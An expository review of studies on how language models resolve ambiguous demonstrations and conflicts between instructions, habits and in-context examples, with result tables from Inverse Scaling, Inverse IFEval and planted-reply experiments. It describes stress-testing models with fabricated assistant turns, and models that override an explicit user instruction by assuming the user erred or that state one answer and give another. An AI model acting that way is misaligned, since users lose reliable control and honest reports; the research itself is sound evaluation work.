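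*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes a possible part of this process. It used two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. Some of the ambiguous demonstrations fitted both changing a word's characters and copying the word. For example, capitalizing a word that already has a capital leaves it unchanged. Attention heads that help represent the task shifted their attention towards the clear demonstrations. Simple Bayesian updating has much the same effect, because only the clear demonstrations change the odds between the possible tasks.

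Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) compare two model sizes in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*. They illustrate the problem with the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris, which could link a country to its capital or to its largest city. Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul point to the largest city. In their theory, the error on an unfamiliar prompt is at most about κ^(L²) times the worst error on pretraining prompts, where κ is greater than 1 and reflects how unusual the prompt is. L measures how sharply the error can change as the prompt changes. Ambiguous demonstrations make L large, because replacing one of them can change which task looks most likely. Better general ability lowers the pretraining error, but a large L can cancel the benefit. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't predict how a particular model will do.

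Tong and colleagues tested two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The models had to name the sport associated with a country in one task and a person associated with a company in the other. The researchers prepared one set of demonstrations that fitted several rules and another that pointed more clearly to the intended one. The table shows accuracy with two and with eight demonstrations, and each accuracy figure is based on about 170 prompts.

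| Task and demonstrations | 30 billion, two | 30 billion, eight | 235 billion, two | 235 billion, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, ambiguous | 12.2% | 16.4% | 26.5% | 20.2% |
| Sports, clear | 17.6% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| People, ambiguous | 73.5% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| People, clear | 90.8% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 84.5% |

Clear demonstrations helped both models on both tasks. With sports, the larger model needed fewer of them. It was 24 points ahead after two, but only 4 after eight, a gap within the variation between repeated runs. Smaller models may catch up in the same way when learning labels.

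The results for people were the opposite. The larger model became less accurate as demonstrations were added, even clear ones, and ended up much less accurate than the smaller model. Tong and colleagues don't explain this. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched one specific name, but a company may have several founders, so a larger model that knew more of the names could have lost points for reasonable answers.

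AmbiBench's sentences were simple enough that an error on a separating example usually meant the model had followed the wrong feature. In the Qwen experiment, an error could also mean that the model didn't know the fact. Tong and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers would have been right under a rival rule, so the larger model's lead on sports may come from knowing more about sport, identifying the task sooner, or both.

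## Do larger models obey an instruction that goes against habit?

An instruction can state the intended task clearly and still ask for something rare in ordinary text, such as a wrong answer to an easy question. The model's training then favours the usual behaviour over the instructed one, even when no demonstrations support it. Size could help, because a larger model should understand the request better, or hurt, because it has also learned the usual behaviour more thoroughly.

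### Early doubts about instructions

In 2021 it was unclear whether models used the meaning of an instruction at all. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They asked models whether one sentence followed from another, and wrapped the sentences in more than 30 templates they had written. Some templates described the task properly, while others asked something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

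The models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. Most learned from labelled examples through fine-tuning, while GPT-3 had its examples in the prompt. Models, including GPT-3, the largest, learned as fast with the irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. The wording had some effect, since every model did better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading template.

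This is weaker evidence against instruction following than it seems. The labels fitted the sentence task whatever the template asked, so a person who saw "is this a sports news?" next to 16 labels unrelated to sport would soon ignore the question too. Removing the examples avoids this problem, but then every model without instruction tuning scored barely above chance. Only T0++ responded differently to every kind of template. A T0 model of the same size, instruction-tuned on fewer datasets, did not.

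Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, changed a word or two in each prompt so that it asked for an incorrect answer or an inappropriate ending. They tested GPT-3 and OPT models of many sizes on nine datasets. Larger models did worse on these reversed prompts, and so did larger InstructGPT and T0 models.

The larger models did not necessarily ignore the instruction more often. Suppose each item has two options and a model ignores the word "incorrect", giving the same answer to both versions of the prompt. If it gets 60% right on the ordinary version, it gets 40% on the reversed one, while a larger model that gets 80% on the ordinary version gets 20% on the reversed one. Both average 50%, which is about what Jang and colleagues found at every size. The larger models were better at the ordinary task but no better at responding to the changed instruction.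 Three 13-year-olds given the same kinds of prompt averaged about 31 points more than the best method for the models.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. They measured size by training compute, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, but in the GPT-3 and Anthropic series all the models were trained on the same amount of text, so only the number of parameters varied.

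Three of the winning tasks give the model an instruction that goes against habit. In Redefine, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. In Memo Trap, the model is told to end a famous quotation in an unusual way. In Resisting Correction, it is told to copy a sentence exactly, including a mistake. The model chooses between two answers. People who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

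The table gives an example of each task and the PaLM models' scores from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

| Task | Example request | Habitual answer | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 3 | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | fonder | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
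| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence containing "prios" | priors | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |

The other model series mostly showed the same decline. On Redefine, the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar decline in programming. When a line of Python swapped the names of two standard functions, larger models were more likely to keep using the names with their usual meanings.

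Wei and colleagues tested whether such trends continue in larger models. Their largest PaLM model had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. With PaLM included, performance still fell with model size on four of the 11 tasks, including Redefine. It fell and then rose on six, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, and rose throughout on one. On both Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, the largest model still did worse than the smallest.

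The smallest PaLM model is a poor baseline for judging whether models follow such instructions, though. It was trained on 40 billion tokens, against 780 billion for the others, and its Memo Trap score is close to chance. Its Redefine score may also partly reflect copying, because the right answer in the example is the digit 4, which is already in the prompt. A small model that tends to repeat recent text would do well without following the redefinition of π.

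Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as completing the famous quotation. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and the largest do the intended task. They call this speculative, but it fits some of the other winning tasks well. In Hindsight Neglect, the model sees ten examples in which the wise bets all won and the unwise ones all lost, then judges whether an unwise bet that happened to win was wise. As PaLM's size increased, its accuracy went from 46.7% to 20.0%, then to 44.8% and 88.3%. The middle-sized models seem to have judged by the outcome, as the examples allowed, while the largest usually judged by the odds.

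McKenzie and colleagues compare this, and a similar failure on Sig Figs, to goal misgeneralization. In Sig Figs, some larger models were asked to round a number to two significant digits but competently rounded it to two decimal places. The largest PaLM model scored 59.9% on the task, up from a low of 26.8%. Size seems to have helped PaLM more with confusable tasks like these than with overriding a memorized phrase or meaning. Negated questions fall somewhere in between. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) found that performance on them can also fall and then rise with size, but that it also depends on the training method and the prompt.

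With a single worked example, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap. One example can hardly teach a model to read a redefinition, so the model probably had the ability already. In Bayesian terms, the example may have raised the probability that the writer meant the odd request literally.

### Asking newer models for the wrong answer

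Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, repeated the idea behind the reversed prompts with five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models had to pick an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. Each model also did every item with an ordinary instruction. The failure rate covers only the items a model could do:

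failure rate = items with the correct ordinary answer under both instructions / items answered correctly under the ordinary instruction

This avoids the problem with the earlier results, where a model could seem to follow the instruction less often just by becoming more accurate. It also better handles items whose labels are disputed. On one sentiment dataset, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the recorded sentiment 10.0% of the time when asked for the opposite, but its failure rate was only 2.7%. Most of the difference came from texts that it had classified differently from the dataset, so reversing its own answer produced the recorded label.

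The table gives the failure rates as percentages, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Task and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option, RACE-Middle | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Wrong option, ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong option, OpenBookQA | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Opposite sentiment, Multi-class Sentiment | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
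| Opposite sentiment, Rotten Tomatoes | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Opposite sentiment, FinancialPhraseBank | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Double the answer, MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Double the answer, Calc-asdiv-a | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Double the answer, MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, almost always obeyed on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks. It must have recognized the right answers and avoided them, because a model choosing at random among four options would pick the right one a quarter of the time. The smallest model's failure rates are harder to interpret. They were lower than the 2-billion-parameter model's on all three multiple-choice datasets, but confusion about the instruction would lower them just as obedience would.

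The 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one on two of the sentiment datasets, and its results there varied greatly with the wording of the instruction. On the financial sentences, the average and spread imply that it almost always obeyed one wording and mostly ignored the other two. Testing only one wording could therefore have greatly overstated or understated how often it obeyed.

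When told to double the answers to MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the largest model failed more than three times as often as the 9-billion-parameter model, although it solved 97% of the problems under the ordinary instruction. The measure may understate the smaller model's failures, because it counts any number other than the original answer as following the instruction, even if the model tried to double the answer and got it wrong. The smaller model solved only 78% of the problems normally, so it probably made more such mistakes. Farajidizaji and Raina did not report how often the models returned exactly twice the answer or test what caused the failures. They also turned off the models' thinking mode and asked for only the final answer, so the models could not work out the original answer in writing before doubling it.

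Jang and colleagues found the opposite trend on a very similar test, even though their largest models had more than six times as many parameters as the largest Qwen3.5 model. Much of the improvement since 2022 must therefore come from better training. Size is the most obvious explanation for the trend within the Qwen3.5 family, since the models share an architecture and a recipe for post-training (the training that follows pretraining). But all five models were post-trained, so the results can't show whether size alone would make a model that has only been pretrained more likely to obey. Greater size may instead make post-training more effective.

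### Instructions that change the form of the answer

Deliberately avoiding a known right answer is a fairly simple departure from habit. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer a multiple-choice question and then change the answer, for example by printing it in capitals, spelling it backwards or adding one to it. They compared the results with the same models' accuracy when asked only for the letter of the right option.

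Larger models lost a smaller share of that accuracy. Qwen2.5 lost 90.5% at 1.5 billion parameters and 37.3% at 72 billion. For Llama models, the loss fell from 87.6% at 1 billion parameters to 52.5% at 70 billion, and the Gemma and Phi families also improved with size. GPT-4o still lost 36.2%. In percentage points, however, the Qwen2.5 models all lost about the same amount, between 30 and 39. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 36% to about 3%, and the largest model's from 81% to about 51%. The larger models' advantage is therefore partly due to their higher starting accuracy.

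Many of these errors may have little to do with habit, because spelling a phrase backwards is hard for a program that reads text in chunks of several letters. Printing the text of the right option instead of its letter requires no extra skill, so it is a purer test of habit. GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 each lost only 4 points on this test, but size had no steady effect. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 20 points, and the 7-billion-parameter one gained 11.

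Instructions that didn't apply also lowered scores, by 10% to 15% even in the strongest models tested. An example is an instruction to add one to any numerical answer when the answer is a word.

### Size against post-training

Qwen3 allows a more direct comparison because two of its sizes come in both an Instruct version and a Thinking version, which reasons in writing before it answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all four models on 1,012 requests that break the conventions of post-training data, half in English and half in Chinese. One type gives ten easy questions and asks the model to get exactly five wrong. Others ask for typing errors, code without comments, or a list of advice with no list formatting.

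| Qwen3 model | All requests, English | All requests, Chinese | Deliberate errors, English | Deliberate errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B Instruct | 30.4 | 31.4 | 14.3 | 6.5 |
| 235B Instruct | 40.3 | 43.3 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| 30B Thinking | 49.2 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| 235B Thinking | 54.2 | 70.6 | 58.4 | 94.6 |

Size helped in every column, but the smaller Thinking model easily beat the larger Instruct model. On deliberate errors, the larger Thinking model scored only about one point higher than the smaller one, despite having almost eight times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues blame the failures on habits from fine-tuning. This comparison is consistent with that explanation, but they tested no models before fine-tuning.

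The Thinking versions were trained differently and could also reason about the request, so the table can't separate the effects of training and reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) offers some evidence that reasoning itself helps. Longer reasoning improved the performance of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap, it helped o3 and o4-mini but hurt Claude Sonnet 4's performance.

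Thinking did not help with every kind of request. Some of Zhang and colleagues' questions had no correct option, and the model was supposed to say so. In one, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day. Their total over 20 days is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. In English, the larger Instruct model scored 34.8% on these questions and the larger Thinking model scored 5.9%. The model is not told to object, so it has to infer that the user would rather hear about the mistake.

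Training for reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics prompts with added constraints, such as using no commas or writing everything in lower case. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did best, meeting every constraint on 50.7% of prompts, while the 32-billion version did so on 43.8%. In the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, however, the rate rose steadily with size, from 17.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 42.6% at 32 billion.

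The four models that Fu and colleagues examined most closely solved a problem while breaking a constraint more often than they got both right. Fu and colleagues also trained four models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, keeping each model's size fixed. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's average mathematics score from 13.6% to 23.1%, but cut the share of prompts on which it met every constraint from 16.0% to 7.9%. The other three models changed by about two points at most, so the evidence for a trade-off at fixed size comes mainly from the Qwen2.5 model.

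Some failures seem to come from the model losing track of the instruction during a long solution. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 met every constraint on 59.3% of prompts instead of 43.8%, but its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

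## Which wins when instructions and demonstrations disagree?

Examples in the prompt can pull a model away from an instruction if they show some other behaviour, just as a habit learned in training can. The Bayesian account predicts that enough examples will outweigh the instruction, but it doesn't predict how many are needed or how model size affects that number. A larger model might follow the instruction through more examples, or it might pick up the pattern from fewer.

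### Planted replies that break an instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, built conversations in which the assistant seems to have disobeyed the user from the start. The user's first message gives an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA", and then asks a factual question. The assistant's replies are planted, and they all break the instruction in the same way, for example by answering "EU". The user keeps asking new questions without commenting on this. After 1 to 50 planted replies, the model answers a question itself, either following the instruction or continuing the pattern.

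The study covered 13 models and two main kinds of instruction. Five fixed-output instructions require the same word or sentence every time, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". Eight fuller tasks require a new response to each question. In one, the user asks for each question to be translated into Russian, but the planted replies translate it into French. In another, the user asks for JavaScript code, but the planted replies use Python. Each model answered 420 prompts per instruction, 35 at each of 12 conversation lengths.

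The table gives the share of prompts on which each model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths. It also gives the first length at which that share was 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed output, followed | Fixed output, planted replies to reach 50% | Fuller tasks, followed | Fuller tasks, planted replies to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Over 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
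| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

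The averages depend on which lengths the researchers chose. Half of the 12 lengths are eight replies or fewer, and a model that always obeyed up to four planted replies and never afterwards would average 33%. Even so, the models differ greatly. With fixed outputs, one contrary reply reduced four models' obedience to 50% or lower, while Llama 3.3 70B still obeyed 95% of the time after 50 contrary replies.

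Size explains little of this. Two families appear in two sizes, and in neither family is there any sign that the larger model follows an instruction for longer. With fixed outputs, the larger Gemma 3 model stopped following it sooner, scoring 8% against the smaller model's 26%, and the 95% intervals (1–15% and 16–35%) do not quite overlap. On fuller tasks the larger Gemma scored 38% and the smaller 32%, a difference well within the margin of error. The larger Qwen3 model scored lower than the smaller one on both kinds of instruction, but their intervals overlap, and with fixed outputs both scores were too close to zero for a difference to show.

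Models of the same size differed far more. Three of the 13 have 70 billion parameters, and they scored 99%, 89% and 2% with fixed outputs. OLMo 3.1 shows the effect of training more clearly, because its developers released 32-billion-parameter versions from three stages of post-training. After the first stage, which trains the model on example responses, it followed 4% of instructions both with fixed outputs and on fuller tasks. The second stage, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, raised these figures to 11% and 22%. The third, which rewards answers that can be verified as correct, brought no further improvement. The second stage mainly helped the model keep following the instruction after the first contrary reply. With fixed outputs, it did so 85% of the time after one planted reply, up from 43%, but all three versions had fallen to zero by 16 replies.

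Camassa and Shiller also compared the scores with results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench, which tests whether a model meets checkable instructions. With fixed outputs, neither correlation was close to significant. On fuller tasks, the correlations were 0.35 for GPQA and 0.55 for IFBench. With 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

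### Why varied replies help some models

Most models followed the instruction more often on fuller tasks. Unlike fixed-output tasks, these require the model to use the question, and the replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller examined these two differences separately in follow-up tests on three models. In one test, the model was told to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while every planted reply said "economics". This required reading the question but giving only a one-word answer. In the other, the model was told to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal while the planted replies were about geography, or the reverse.

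| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Random facts about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Fuller tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Camassa and Shiller name variety as the main source of robustness because varied replies made a large difference to Gemma and GPT-5.2, while reading the question made little. One likely reason is that a model can copy a repeated word exactly. Prompts with fixed outputs resemble those in Liu's experiments, where every demonstration had the same label and models often just repeated it.

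Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, following instructions almost perfectly with fixed outputs and much less often when the replies varied. The researchers attribute this to the model being near its ceiling in both follow-up tests, but 51% and 73% are far from a ceiling. Llama 3.1 70B also did much worse on fuller tasks than with fixed outputs. Variety therefore seems to help models that tend to copy, and the Llama models hardly copied, for unknown reasons.

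A wider test suggests that copying is common but not universal. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed prompts where repeating a nearby demonstration gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the 17 models tested preferred the copied answer. Most of the others preferred the answer based on the whole prompt, and models with that preference tended to be more accurate.

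### Instructions that match trained values

Four of the fixed-output instructions form two pairs. In the first pair, the user asks for "I love being helpful" after planted replies of "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. The second pair does the same with sentences saying the earth is round or flat. On average, models followed the instruction 32% of the time when the user asked for the helpful sentence and 18% when the user asked for the unhelpful one. For the sentences about the earth, they followed it 33% of the time when the user asked for the true one and 23% when the user asked for the false one.

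Most of this effect came from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the instructions that matched its training and 6% of those that did not. The gap was 28 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for GPT-5.2, and one or less for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

Camassa and Shiller take this to mean that models follow instructions more reliably when they agree with them. But swapping the sentences changes the pattern in the examples as well as the instruction. Opus may have produced the friendly or true sentence most of the time, whether the instruction or the examples called for it, much as models in the flipped-label tests kept to a word's ordinary meaning. Its overall average implies that it followed the instruction about 60% of the time in the remaining condition, "USA" against "EU", where its training presumably favours neither answer. That figure is probably the best guide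 to how it weighs an instruction against examples.

The effect varied widely between models on fuller tasks, where the user asked the model to show in its answers that it liked or disliked being helpful. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to show liking 48 points more often than the one to show dislike, while Kimi K2 followed it 51 points less often. The average gap across all models was 4 points.

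### Reasoning before answering

Two of the models can reason in writing before they answer, and this helped both greatly. With reasoning on, Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% with fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on fuller tasks, and GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on fuller tasks.

GPT-5.2's gain with fixed outputs is less certain because the paper gives inconsistent figures. Without reasoning, the model scored 10% over the five fixed-output conditions in the main results, but 17% in the comparison with reasoning. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and including the one-word classification test, where the model also scored 17%, would raise the average only to about 11%. With reasoning, the score is 64% in one place and 53% in another. Whichever figures are right, reasoning raised the score by at least 36 points.

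Three of Hermes-4's chains of reasoning show how it could still fail. In the first, the user had asked for Russian and the assistant had given French 43 times. The model noticed the conflict, wavered, and decided that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction and wanted French. In the second, the user had asked for "I hate being helpful", and the model concluded that the assistant's programming must rule out negative statements, then continued the pattern.

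In the third and strangest case, after eight replies of "EU", the model correctly inferred that the user wanted "USA", called the earlier replies a mistake and wrote that it would answer "USA" from then on, but it answered "EU" again. The model had understood the request, but the pattern of earlier replies still determined its answer, so a better grasp of what people want would not have been enough to fix the problem. Camassa and Shiller do not say how often this happened.

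*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in problem solving. Failed attempts in the prompt lowered the performance of 11 models by 10 to 20% and led them to make structurally similar errors. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking eliminated the effect.

Camassa and Shiller also asked models to predict, just before the last question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting "pattern" would have been right about 73% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. Llama 3.3 70B predicted in 14% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but it did so in 93%.

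Making the prediction changed the behaviour of some models. GPT-5.2 rose from following 10% of the instructions to following 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41% to 14%. The request for a prediction describes both the instructed behaviour and the pattern, so it may have reminded the models of either one.

### What would a sensible reader answer?

Scoring the instructed answer as correct assumes that the user still wants it, but later turns in an ordinary conversation can revise an earlier request. If a user asks for Russian, gets French 43 times and never objects, French may be acceptable by then, so Hermes-4's reasoning in the first example is not absurd.

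The planted replies came from the assistant, though, so they carry no direct information about the user's wishes. The evidence is that the user didn't object to them. Suppose there is an initial 1% chance that the user doesn't mind the other answer, and that a user who did mind would let each wrong reply pass half the time. Each wrong reply the user lets pass then doubles the odds that they don't mind, and after seven, they more likely than not don't mind. If a user who minded would let each one pass nine times out of ten, perhaps because a program is sending the questions, it takes 44 wrong replies to reach that point.

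On these assumptions, a sensible reader could defend either answer in the longer conversations. After one or two planted replies, only following the instruction is defensible, especially since it explicitly covers every question in the conversation. Silent consent therefore can't explain why, with fixed outputs, four models disobeyed at least half the time after one planted reply and eight did after two.

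A variant of the experiment removed most of the ambiguity. The user warned the model that some of the assistant's outputs would be hardcoded, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should then take care to give the instructed answer. Six models did the "USA" task with and without this warning.

| Model | Followed without warning | Followed with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 54% |
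| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

Five models improved, so they had probably been treating the planted replies partly as evidence of what the user wanted. But several still mostly continued a pattern the user had told them to disregard, and the larger Gemma again did worse than the smaller one. Camassa and Shiller suggest that Llama's drop is noise from the smaller sample, which had 15 trials at each length. But a drop from 100% to 52% is very unlikely to happen by chance, even in a single batch of 15. The warning has to mention the unwanted answer, which may have made Llama more likely to produce it.

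When a user asks for a correct sum, earlier wrong answers are no reason to think the user now wants wrong ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They planted errors in the model's earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

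When the earlier answers were all correct, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, and that an answer history full of errors makes another error more likely. The drop in accuracy is the most direct evidence that size alone does not stop a model's earlier replies from influencing it, although larger models also had more accuracy to lose.

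Turning thinking on kept the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, whereas Hermes-4 analyzed them in its reasoning and sometimes concluded that it should follow them. Reasoning may therefore help most when it leads a model to work through the task without relying on earlier answers.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a more natural version, in which the assistant has given a wrong answer and the user has not noticed. Performance on mathematics and coding problems dropped by 38% to 40% in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On other tests with smaller models, repeating a mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least 14% more.

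### A single later sentence

Examples can also come from the user, and these are better evidence of what the user means. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) illustrates this with the request "Put the kettle on". If the speaker then asks whether there is any orange juice left, the listener understands that the plan has changed, although the speaker hasn't withdrawn the request.

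In their experiment, the researchers instructed the model to interpret one word as if it were another. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, sometimes preceded by one other sentence with no stated connection to the instruction. The researchers used all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words and recorded the probability the model assigned to each word in the pair as the completion.

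The instruction alone worked well. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" and the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray" illustrate the average result. The instruction raised the probability of "letter" from 0% to 59% and lowered that of "mouse" from 18% to 2%. A sentence that used a word oddly, such as "The letter eats crumbs", had little effect without an instruction before it.

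Combining an instruction with a sentence gave four different results:

| Instruction | Sentence that follows | Effect on the instructed completion |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

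So one sentence could undo an explicit instruction, whereas for most models in the planted-reply experiments it took several replies. In the second row this seems reasonable, since the user has apparently swapped the meanings of the words.

The right answer in the third row is less clear. The instruction is about how to read a word, but the test measures which word the model writes. A literal-minded person told to read "letter" as "mouse" would still write that the cat chased a mouse, and the later sentence, which uses "mouse" in the ordinary way, would confirm this. By that standard, the instruction misled the model at first and the sentence brought it back to the right answer. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge the gap between reading and writing a word. On 56 of the pairs, they tried other wordings, including one that told the model not to change which words it produced. The overall pattern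 stayed the same, so the distinction apparently had little effect on the model's output.

The experiment used only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so it doesn't show how model size affects the result. A larger model might keep to the instruction more firmly, or might respond more to the hint in the later sentence.

### When the examples agree with the instruction

If a model disobeys an instruction that conflicts with the examples, it has not necessarily given priority to the examples, because it might have failed to follow the instruction even without them. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested very simple instructions with no conflict. Their prompts told models to answer a multiple-choice question with only a letter, only a number or only a Roman numeral, to match the option labels. Some prompts also contained three solved examples in the required format.

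The table gives the share of answers from the Qwen models that used a permitted label, right or wrong, averaged over the three formats.

| Qwen size | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 40.1% | 42.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| 7 billion | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| 14 billion | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| 32 billion | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| 72 billion | 84.7% | 93.6% |

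Examples helped at four sizes and hurt at three, with no clear pattern by size. Lim and Lim conclude that the ability to learn from examples does not rise steadily with size, but this relies rather heavily on small differences. At 0.5, 1.5 and 32 billion parameters the change was under three points, and the 14-billion model had little room to improve. Size has a clearer effect on following the instruction without examples, which jumps between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Even this effect does not appear in the Llama family, where the 1- and 3-billion models used permitted labels about twice as often as the 70-billion ones. The researchers also compressed every model to save memory and ran the largest on only 5% of the questions.

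Most of the errors came from models writing a number when the prompt asked for a letter or a Roman numeral, a habit of the kind described in the previous section. Three examples did not help the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model overcome it. With Roman numerals, the share of its answers that used a permitted label fell from 99% to 82% when the examples were added.

The layout of the examples may have contributed to this. Lim and Lim put them in the same block of text as the question. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared that layout with one that presents the same two solved examples as earlier chat turns. Llama 3.2 3B answered about 88% of easy science questions correctly with no examples and about 89% with examples as chat turns. With the examples in the same block as the question, it got between 37% and 78% right in different runs. Two even smaller models also lost accuracy when the examples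 were in the same block and gained when they were chat turns. Small chat models can therefore fail to benefit from examples because they don't recognize where the examples end and the question begins.

### Order and the speaker's role

In the planted-reply conversations, the instruction always came first, followed by the examples. Each added reply therefore strengthened the pattern and moved the instruction further from the final question. Camassa and Shiller did not test placing the instruction later, so their results can't show how much of the pattern's influence came from its being more recent.

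Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested the effect of order directly, using conflicts between instructions rather than between instructions and examples. They gave 14 open models, from 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters, tasks such as naming the fields in a file, with two or more incompatible instructions about how to do them. When two instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the instructions came in separate messages from the user, a tool or a saved note, Qwen3 models followed the later one 69% to 89% of the time, Qwen3.5 models 60% to 81% and OpenAI's gpt-oss models 51% to 58%.

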